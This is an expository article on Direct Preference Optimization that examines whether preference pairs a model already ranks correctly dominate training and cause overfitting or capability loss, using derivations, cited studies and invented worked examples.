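# What pairwise preference training does to examples the model already ranks correctly

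## How pairwise preference training works, and the claim about easy data

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model, after pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Developers show the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and adjust it so that the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. They use these comparisons to train qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, clarity, when to refuse, and how much to say. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs.

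The model ranks many of those pairs correctly before preference training begins, or soon after, but training continues on them anyway. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 blame these pairs for wasted training or for a known side effect of preference training, in which models sometimes get worse at mathematics, coding or following exact instructions. The proposed explanation is that the model overfits to easy data. Evaluating it requires some background, starting with what it means for a model to assign a probability to a response.

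### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y₁ its first token, and π the model. Multiplying several hundred probabilities below one gives an extremely small number, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −139. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and long responses score lower just because they are long. Differences between log-probabilities are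 easier to interpret. A response whose log-probability is 4 higher than another's is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, raises this sum for example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The model learns to imitate every answer in the data, and nothing marks a similar answer as worse. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the better response of each pair. The models hardly improved at giving that response more probability than the worse one. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning never showed them the worse response, which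 preference training includes.

### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the original procedure, developers sample two answers from the fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. In Anthropic's early interface, which Lambert describes, labellers talked with a model and rated their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The developers reduced these ratings to a better-or-worse label before training, so the loss treats a strong preference the same as a near tie. The strength of a preference is also hard to recover afterwards, because most datasets have a single rater per pair or, as Chen and colleagues point out, publish only the aggregated verdict.

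The label "chosen" records only which of the two answers the judge preferred. Both may be right, or both wrong.

AI judges now produce most of the popular datasets for DPO. For UltraFeedback, the first prominent one, a strong model scores other models' outputs, and the dataset's makers pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, avoided closely matched pairs by taking the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. This approach, known as Delta Learning, is based on the idea that the contrast within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses. Developers can also build pairs mechanically, by matching a right answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one, or a poem that obeys an instruction about its first letters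 with a poem written without the instruction. Pairs made like this presumably include many that a capable judge could easily rank, so it has, if anything, become more important to know what such pairs do in training.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train on comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p above zero, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Now write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and call r the reward. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen response's strength gives

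P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside it is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means 73 per cent for the chosen response, 2 means 88 per cent and 4 means 98 per cent. Only the difference counts. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing.

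A reward model is a network that learns to supply these rewards. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they adjust it until the labels they observed are as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the network scores both responses the same, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 2.127 at a margin of −2, where the network ranks the responses in the wrong order.

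In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### How DPO does without the reward model

That last step needs a restraint, and DPO grows out of the form the restraint takes. The objective is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

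The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. A model that moves too far from the reference produces text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and it may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

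Their derivation begins from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Flip its sign, divide by β, and what remains is the divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide. So the best possible model is the reweighted reference itself:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

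The numerator is a response's old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For text, there are far too many possible responses to compute that sum.

Next, turn the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

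which still contains the troublesome sum. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. Put the model under training in place of π*, take the negative logarithm as before, and the DPO loss drops out:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

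This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Lambert's *Lecture 6* implements the whole loss in four lines of code, three subtractions and a log-sigmoid.

In this form, β sets how much a change in log-probability changes the reward. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a reward margin of 1 requires the log-probability gap between the two responses to widen by 10, which multiplies their probability ratio by about 22,000. With β at 0.5, the gap needs to widen by only 2, which multiplies the ratio by about 7. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference as the loss falls.

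### One pair, with numbers

In this example, the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. It assigns a log-probability of −50 to the chosen response and −54 to the rejected one, so the chosen response is about 55 times as probable. The example uses β = 0.1. The figures here and below are invented, but the calculations use the actual loss.

| Moment in training | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Implicit reward of chosen | Implicit reward of rejected | Reward margin | Loss |
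|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Some way in | −49 | −58 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Later | −49 | −73 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

At the start the trained model is an exact copy of the reference. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.693 despite the 55-fold lead. A pair that the reference model had the wrong way round, with −54 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, would start at 0.693 as well. DPO measures change from the reference, and at the first step nothing has changed yet. ("Ranked correctly" can therefore refer to the probabilities or to the margin, and the two can disagree.)

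By the last row, the chosen response is about 26 billion times as probable as the rejected one. The model ranked the pair correctly throughout, but the loss is still above zero, so the pair still contributes to the update, though less than at the start.

### The claim, taken apart

Preference training can reduce a model's abilities, as the explanation assumes. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two open models from 2024 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged each model's scores on five tests covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. After training on the harmlessness pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average fell from 76.86 to 71.44, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell only from 81.52 to 80.03,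 so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the model.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the overfitting explanation in *DA-DPO*, which studies models that take images as well as text. They report that ordinary DPO makes these models invent fewer details about a picture but often weakens their general abilities. They attribute the weakening to an imbalance in the data, which makes the model overfit to pairs whose responses are far apart in quality and learn too little from the close ones. The argument has three premises.

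1. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep taking a large share of the update.
2. Fitting those pairs further is overfitting.
3. That overfitting is what costs the model capability.

Support for the premise about the update goes back to 2024, when Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small model even then, on HH-RLHF. When the loss on validation pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly by probability. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. This is suggestive, but margins are weak evidence of which pairs drove the training, because an easy pair's margin can also widen through updates from other, similar pairs. Establishing the premise requires examining the updates themselves.

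Whether the extra fitting is overfitting depends first on how the word is defined. Overfitting ordinarily means improvement on the training pairs that does not carry over to unseen pairs from the same source. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) instead uses the word whenever a loss puts an aggressive update on a pair that is already in order. On that definition, the second premise follows from the first without any check on unseen pairs. This is a legitimate way to describe wasted effort, but it does not show that the model fails to generalise. A related fault is over-optimisation, in which the model improves on the trained objective, even on unseen pairs, while the quality people wanted gets worse.

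The premise about capability is a causal claim, and there are competing explanations. Kim and colleagues also hold correctly ordered pairs partly responsible, but they propose a different mechanism. They argue that when the reference model already strongly favours the chosen response, the model being trained learns almost nothing from further updates, which still push its parameters away from where they were. This drift could damage a model even if it generalises well to new preference pairs. Kim and colleagues also put some of the blame on pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong and on pairs whose responses differ greatly in length.

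The premises are separate, so any one can be false while the others are true. Easy pairs might dominate the update yet teach something that generalises, or a model might memorise its preference data without getting worse at arithmetic. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a real case in which some of the premises held and others did not, from eight training runs on 549 pairs with a version of DPO that adjusts for response length. The average reward margin reached 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on held-out ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. Performance on an extraction task did not measurably change, but scores fell by 3.52 points on a task requiring JSON output and by 30.16 on a routing task.

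## What it means for a pair to be already ranked correctly

The overfitting explanation starts from pairs that the model "already ranks correctly", but that phrase has several meanings in papers on preference training. In some, it means that the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In others, it means that the reward margin is above zero. In still others, a pair counts as easy because an outside judge gave its two responses very different scores. A pair can meet only one of these definitions, so a result about pairs that are easy in one sense may not hold for pairs that are easy in another.

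### Probability order and reward order

A pair's likelihood gap under a model is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The pair is likelihood-correct under that model when the gap is above zero. The reference model's gap stays fixed throughout training, while the trained model's gap can change at every step, so a pair can be likelihood-correct under one model and not the other.

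A pair is reward-correct when its reward margin is above zero. Rearranging the DPO loss shows how the two ideas are related:

reward margin = β × (trained model's gap − reference model's gap)

A pair is therefore reward-correct whenever its gap has grown since training began, even if the gap is still negative. Two invented pairs, with β at 0.1, show how the two orders can differ.

| | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Likelihood gap | Reward margin | Loss |
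|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, reference | −50 | −60 | 10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Pair A, trained | −58 | −62 | 4 | −0.6 | 1.037 |
| Pair B, reference | −60 | −50 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Pair B, trained | −58 | −55 | −3 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

After training, the model still makes pair A's chosen response about 55 times as probable as the rejected one. The reference model made it 22,000 times as probable, so the pair is likelihood-correct but reward-wrong. In pair B, the rejected response is still 20 times as probable as the chosen one, but the pair is reward-correct because its log-probability gap has narrowed from −10 to −3. Pair B has the lower loss, although the model still ranks it incorrectly by probability.

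Both pairs start at a loss of 0.693, even though the reference model ranks pair A correctly and pair B incorrectly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by letting β grow very large. The loss divided by β then approaches zero if the trained gap exceeds the reference gap, and otherwise approaches the shortfall. To bring that limit to zero, the trained gap has to reach 10 for pair A but only −10 for pair B.

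The two orders are easy to confuse. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Chen and colleagues for the finding that DPO often fails to correct wrong rankings made by the implicit reward model before training. Chen and colleagues measured probabilities, however, and every implicit reward is zero before training, so the implicit reward model has no wrong rankings to correct. The confusion matters because FocalPO, a variant of DPO, sets each pair's weight from its reward margin, and the pairs it treats as correctly ranked may not be the ones that were likelihood-correct in the earlier experiment.

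Researchers call the share of likelihood-correct pairs ranking accuracy, and the share of reward-correct pairs reward accuracy. The two can differ widely for the same model. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of how well reward models handle subtle differences and style, evaluates four DPO models trained from the same 13-billion-parameter reference model on different preference datasets. Their accuracy was between 57.5 and 62.1 per cent when scored with the reference model, and between 44.6 and 54.4 per cent when scored without it. One model fell from 58.8 per cent, which is above chance, to 44.6 per cent, which is below it.

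Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two because users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference. They found that ranking accuracy can rise while judges' preference for the model's answers falls, and they do not present it as a measure of quality.

### Length changes the answer

Long responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so length alone can put a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the chosen response has 25 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and the rejected one has 10 tokens with an average of −4. The totals are −50 and −40, so the rejected response ranks higher by total even though the chosen one ranks higher by average. Dividing the total by the number of tokens is called length normalisation, and it can reverse the order without any change in the model.

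Chosen responses are usually longer, so total log-probability often ranks them below the rejected ones. On the test pairs of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, Chen and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy for Zephyr-7B-DPO of 23.4 per cent by total log-probability and 42.5 per cent by average log-probability per token. The first figure is so far below chance that length must explain much of it. In one of the pairs they list as hardest for Pythia 2.8B, the chosen response is a long paragraph on comparing VPN services and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability was 457.6 higher for the rejected reply, which is very weak evidence of which reply the model would rate as better advice.

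Researchers disagree about whether to compare responses by their total log-probability or by the average per token. Chen and colleagues report both but warn that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that the average is closer to what guides generation, and point out that it is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search and multiple-choice tests. For ordinary sampling the total is the right quantity, since it gives the chance of producing the whole response. But it also ranks nearly any short reply above a longer one, so the average is probably the fairer comparison when the lengths differ a lot.

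Reward order can also differ from the order by average log-probability. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and looked at the training pairs that ended up reward-correct. In almost half of them, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability, so knowing that a pair was reward-correct gave almost no information about its order by that measure.

SimPO removes the mismatch by using β times the average log-probability as the reward, with no reference model. Unlike DPO's reward, SimPO's can therefore rank a pair correctly before training. If the initial model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one, the pair starts with a positive margin.

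### Easy according to a judge

A judge's score gap comes from outside the model being trained. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters to score several responses to each prompt, then built pairs with wide or narrow score gaps. The scores stay fixed throughout training and don't depend on the trained model's probabilities. A pair can therefore be easy for the judge but likelihood-wrong. For example, the judge could score a long, careful answer far above a short, careless one while the reference model gives the short one a much higher probability.

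Pairs with wider score gaps also tend to have better chosen responses. In one comparison by Pan and colleagues, the chosen responses averaged −2.98 on the judge's scale in the wide-gap set and −3.56 in the narrow-gap set. An effect attributed to wide gaps may therefore come from better chosen responses. To control for this, Pan and colleagues built further sets that kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the gap.

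*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats a pair as difficult when the implicit rewards of its two responses are close together. Before training, this gap is zero for every pair, so it has to be measured with a model already trained with DPO. A pair's difficulty therefore depends on that model and its reference model, and using different models might sort the same data differently.

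*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests several DPO variants on UltraFeedback, comparing each model's implicit reward differences with the differences in the dataset's judge scores. The most accurate variant beat the nearest baseline by about 8 percentage points. It ordered more of the weakly preferred pairs correctly, but its accuracy dropped on pairs with larger score differences. Another variant was less accurate, although its reward differences correlated better with the scores. A model's implicit reward can therefore misorder a pair that looks obvious to a judge, and a model can order many pairs correctly without its margins reflecting how clear each preference was.

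### How often tuned models order pairs correctly

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues measured it for 16 open models on six preference datasets, sampling 1,000 examples from each dataset. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60 per cent, whether measured by total or average log-probability, even though DPO's loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

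Some of the models are available both before and after DPO. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, Tulu 2 7B scored 46.7 per cent by total log-probability before DPO and 46.1 per cent after it, while Zephyr 7B went from 46.2 to 46.5. Both changes are well within the sampling error for 1,000 examples. Scores were high on only one dataset, a synthetic one, where most models scored above 90 per cent by average log-probability. Tulu 2 scored 94.3 per cent there before DPO and 94.4 after it.

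These scores are weaker evidence about DPO than they appear, because most of them come from datasets the models may never have trained on. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores DPO models by their implicit rewards, lists the tuned Tulu 2 7B among models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues did test models on UltraFeedback, but they required a model to put four responses in exactly the right order. Chance would achieve this about 4 per cent of the time, so those scores cannot be compared with the others. *RewardBench* also gives the same Tulu model 97.5 per cent on its chat section but only 47.7 per cent on older preference test sets. Low scores on unfamiliar human-preference data therefore also occur when models are scored by implicit reward instead of ranking accuracy.

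Perfect training would not necessarily put every pair in the right order either. Chen and colleagues derive what the ideal solution of DPO does to a pair when a proportion α of raters prefers the chosen response:

ideal gap = reference gap + (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α))

If 75 per cent of raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the gap widens by about 11. A gap that starts at −10 ends just above zero, but one that starts at −20 ends at about −9, so the model still assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood. That is the correct result for this objective, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs a moderate preference.

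They applied this formula to AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair. For four tuned models, the median ideal ranking accuracy by total log-probability ranged from 93 to 99 per cent, while the actual accuracy ranged from 40 to 42 per cent. The shortfall is real, but the calculation probably overstates it. Where all four raters agreed, it assumed odds of about 1,000 to 1, which widens the log-probability gap between the two responses by 69 at β = 0.1. Four votes are weak evidence for such odds. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41 per cent of the time, and the gap should ideally widen by only 14.

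### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each model. In each run, they followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model ranked them correctly and whether the current model did.

The earlier figure for Pythia 2.8B, which corrected under 10 per cent of misranked pairs, was measured at the point of lowest validation loss. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, that point came at the end of the first epoch, or pass through the data. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, while validation loss was rising. Like pair B, many misranked pairs stayed in the wrong order even though their margins rose. Margins also rose on pairs already in the right order, except for a group that ended up in the wrong order.

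Their Theorem 4.1 gives the exact loss at which a pair's order changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one, so that a positive c means the reference has the pair the wrong way round. Then the trained model has the pair likelihood-correct if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The reward margin equals β times the trained gap plus βc, so the trained gap is at least zero exactly when the margin is at least βc. Since the loss falls steadily as the margin grows, this happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc).

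If β is 0.1 and the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly with c = 20, then βc is 2 and the threshold is 0.127. The loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the order changes, which requires the ratio of the two probabilities to shift by a factor of about 485 million. A milder error with c = 5 is much easier to correct, because its threshold is 0.474. For a pair the reference model ranks correctly with c = −20, the threshold is 2.127, so the loss could triple from 0.693 and the model would still rank the pair correctly.

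For the VPN pair, c is 457.6, which gives a threshold of roughly 10⁻²⁰ at β = 0.1. The pair's loss rose from 0.693 at the start to an average of 3.05 after training, so DPO had moved the pair in the wrong direction.

The theorem follows from algebra alone and holds for any model and dataset. It gives the distance to the threshold, but only experiments can show how often training closes that distance. Chen and colleagues also prove a related result for IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss is lowest when the gap has widened by a fixed amount. If the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly by more than that amount, the pair is still ranked incorrectly when the loss reaches zero.

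The experimental result has narrower support than the theorem because it comes from one dataset and three models, none newer than 2023. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on one dataset. The closest later test is by Yang and colleagues, who used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with preference pairs built on UltraFeedback prompts. They report that for 45.5 per cent of the pairs, the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that even the ideal solution would still rank it higher.

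That figure is close to a count of likelihood-wrong pairs, because the average widening under the ideal solution is small compared with the spread of the reference gaps. Yang and colleagues put the average widening at 0.20 and the standard deviation of the gaps at 46.69. At β = 0.1, a widening of 0.20 implies that raters prefer the chosen response 50.5 per cent of the time, which probably reflects the scale of the reward scores more than a real near-tie between the responses. The spread of the gaps does not depend on that scale, and it shows that values of c in the tens are common on a newer model too. The count also implies that the reference model ranked roughly half of the pairs correctly before DPO began.

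Yang and colleagues also followed pairs like pair B, which are reward-correct but likelihood-wrong, through DPO training. They first deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, which left between 53.2 and 60.1 per cent of pairs likelihood-wrong initially. The share of pairs like pair B started at zero, rose as their gaps began to close, and then fell as some became correctly ordered, though many others stopped just short of that. This fits the pattern in the earlier experiment, even though the model was newer and the data different. But because the reference models were deliberately worsened, the results cannot show how many pairs would flip in an ordinary run.

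## How strongly a correctly ranked pair keeps pulling on the model

The overfitting explanation requires that pairs the model already ranks correctly supply a large share of the update. We can check much of this by using the derivative of the DPO loss to calculate how strongly a single pair pulls on the model. The share also depends on how many such pairs the dataset contains and whether their gradients point in the same direction.

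### The gradient of one pair

A gradient lists, for every parameter of the model, how fast a quantity rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Write m for a pair's reward margin, so that its loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m) × (1 − σ(m)), which gives

d(loss)/dm = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

The margin is β × (trained gap − reference gap), and the reference gap is fixed, so only the trained model's two log-probabilities contribute:

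gradient of loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The bracketed term is the direction that most quickly increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The gradient weight, σ(−m), is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the wrong ranking at the current rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the weight is largest where the implicit rewards put a pair in the wrong order. DPO therefore already reduces the pull of easy pairs, if easy means a large reward margin. Rafailov and colleagues also found that removing the weight can make the language model degenerate.

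### How fast the pull fades

The table shows the weight at several margins. The last two columns convert each margin into the change in the log-probability gap since training began, in nats (natural-log units).

| Reward margin | Gradient weight | Change in gap at β = 0.1 | Change in gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | −10 nats | −2 nats |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10 nats | 2 nats |
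| 2 | 0.12 | 20 nats | 4 nats |
| 4 | 0.018 | 40 nats | 8 nats |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 70 nats | 14 nats |

A pair's weight falls slowly at first as its margin grows. In the invented example, the chosen response ended up 26 billion times as probable as the rejected one, but the margin was only 2, so the pair kept about a quarter of its starting weight. Beyond a margin of about 3, each additional unit of margin divides the weight by nearly e, or about 2.7.

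With a smaller β, a pair's weight fades more slowly. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO over β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.01, widening the log-probability gap by 20 nats multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by almost 500 million but produces a margin of only 0.2. The pair's weight is then 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start.

β also multiplies the whole gradient, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, emphasises. At the first step, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is exactly −β/2 for every pair. Kruzhilov checked this with Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain gradient descent. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of β.

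A larger β makes a pair pull harder at first, but the pull fades faster as the gap widens. At the start, a pair pulls five times as hard with β at 0.5 as with β at 0.1. The two pulls are equal once the gap has widened by about 5 nats, and by 20 nats the pull with β at 0.1 is about 500 times as strong. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives a similar effect for SimPO's loss, where a larger β strengthens updates on pairs that are behind and makes the pull fade faster on pairs that are ahead.

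AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. Kruzhilov notes that this partly hides the effect of β on the size of the update. It should also make the steps shrink by less than the weights when the weights of all pairs fall together. A pair's share of the total weight is then a better guide to its influence than its weight alone.

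### Many easy pairs together

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs are easy, with a margin of 3, and the other 100 are hard, with a margin of −1. Each easy pair has a weight of 0.047 and each hard pair has a weight of 0.73, about 15 times as much. The easy pairs have a total weight of 43 and the hard pairs 73, so the easy pairs still supply about 37 per cent of the weight. They would supply 77 per cent if their margin were only 1, and 1 per cent if it were 7.

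At the start of DPO, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, so the same 900 pairs supply 90 per cent of the total weight. Likelihood-correct pairs also start with a share of the weight equal to their share of the dataset, whether the reference model favours the chosen response by 1 nat or by 100.

The weight at the start of training matters a lot because DPO runs are often short. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 24,248 pairs of code answers for a single epoch, in batches of 256. Each pair was therefore used in only one of about 95 updates. In such a run, every pair in the first batch has a weight of 0.5, however easy it is, and even a pair in the last batch has a lower weight only if training on the other pairs has already widened its gap.

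As training continues and some pairs separate, the pairs whose margins are still small come to dominate the gradient, as Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) prove in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. At the average training margin of 7.12 in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a pair has a weight of only 0.0008. Easy pairs are therefore most likely to take a large share of the update early in a run, when β is small, or when they far outnumber the other pairs.

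### Equal weights, unequal updates

The weight multiplies the bracket in the gradient formula, and the bracket varies a great deal from pair to pair. Long responses have more tokens to sum over and tend to produce larger gradients, so Meng and colleagues argue that they can dominate DPO training. (In a reward model, the distance between the internal representations of the two responses plays a similar part.)

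*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that the push on a chosen token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is also proportional to one minus the token's probability. At the same weight, a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.95 therefore gets a twentieth of the push that a very unlikely token gets.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, similarly argues that the weight suppresses only extremely easy pairs, while moderately easy ones are numerous and the gradients of their rejected responses can be large and noisy. This argument is based on the formula, not on a measurement of how much those pairs contribute.

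Gradients from different pairs can also reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose every pair in the earlier example has a bracket of length 1. If the 900 easy pairs all point the same way, their combined pull has length 43. If the 100 hard pairs point in unrelated directions, their combined pull has length only about 7, despite their larger total weight. If instead the easy pairs point in unrelated directions and the hard pairs all point the same way, the lengths are about 1.4 and 73. The easy pairs can therefore have 37 per cent of the weight and contribute almost any share of the update.

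Xu and colleagues write the change in one pair's margin as a sum over all pairs, in which each term is a weight multiplied by the overlap between two gradients. Once a pair's own weight is close to zero, the other pairs determine whether its margin rises or falls. To test for harmful interference, they reduced the strength of the rejected response's term. Accuracy on 50 hard examples was 97 per cent with the term at half strength and 87 per cent at three-quarter strength. This is weak evidence, because ordinary DPO ranged from 82 to 98 per cent across three random seeds, which is wider than the difference between the two settings.

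Cai and colleagues provide better evidence that pairs with the same initial weight can have different effects. For each prompt, they sampled several wrong answers from one small model and used as the rejected response either one that was likely under the reference model or one that was unlikely. They matched the answers on length and on the share of unit tests passed. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on the unlikely answers solved 63.14 per cent of its test problems, compared with 61.88 per cent for the one trained on the likely answers. Pairs with an unlikely rejected response are easier by likelihood, so the easier pairs were slightly more useful here.

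### The reference gap as a target

Written out in full, the gradient weight is

weight = σ( β × (reference gap − trained gap) )

DPO's weight on a pair is 0.5 when the trained gap equals the reference gap, and it falls below 0.5 only when the trained gap is larger. The reference gap is positive for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly and negative for pairs that it ranks incorrectly, so DPO requires a larger trained gap on the correctly ranked pairs to bring the weight down to the same level.

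Suppose two pairs both have a trained gap of 4, with β at 0.1. The pair with a reference gap of 10 has a weight of 0.65, and the pair with a reference gap of −10 has a weight of 0.20. The trained model prefers the chosen response equally strongly in both pairs, but the pair that the reference model already ranked correctly pulls about three times as hard.

The first pair's gap, however, has fallen by 6 nats since training began, while the second's has risen by 14. DPO therefore gives likelihood-correct pairs more weight only when they are compared with pairs that have the same trained gap. Pairs whose gaps have changed by the same amount get equal weight, whether or not the reference model ranked them correctly.

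### Cho's argument

In *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post written shortly after SimPO appeared in 2024, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho argues for a stronger asymmetry. Cho first gives the reference gap its own coefficient, λ, where the original loss uses β for both gaps. The separate coefficient lets the developer correct for how sharply a reference model separates responses, which can differ between two models that rank every response identically.

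Cho then replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a pair reaches its target:

loss = max(0, λ × reference gap − β × trained gap)

The two gaps are equal at first, so if λ is larger than β, the loss starts above zero for pairs the reference model ranks correctly and at zero for pairs it ranks incorrectly. The model then learns only from pairs it already ranks correctly, by widening their gaps. If λ is zero, it learns only from pairs it ranks incorrectly. Cho calls the first pattern a weird way to regularise, since it keeps the model close to the reference by training it on pairs where it has little left to learn.

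The argument depends on both changes to the loss. The table shows the initial state of two pairs with β = 0.1, under Cho's hinge loss and under a logistic loss with the same coefficients.

| Coefficient λ | Reference gap | Hinge loss at the start | Logistic weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | zero, no learning | 0.27 |
| 0 | −10 | above zero, learning | 0.73 |
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 10 | zero, no learning | 0.50 |
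| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | −10 | zero, no learning | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 10 | above zero, learning | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | −10 | zero, no learning | 0.27 |

With λ equal to β, as in ordinary DPO, the hinge loss starts at zero for every pair and the asymmetry disappears. Cho acknowledges that the model would then learn almost nothing, and suggests that the original DPO loss would also start very close to zero. But the original loss is logistic, and it starts by giving every pair half the maximum gradient weight. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients and confirmed that they have the size this weight predicts.

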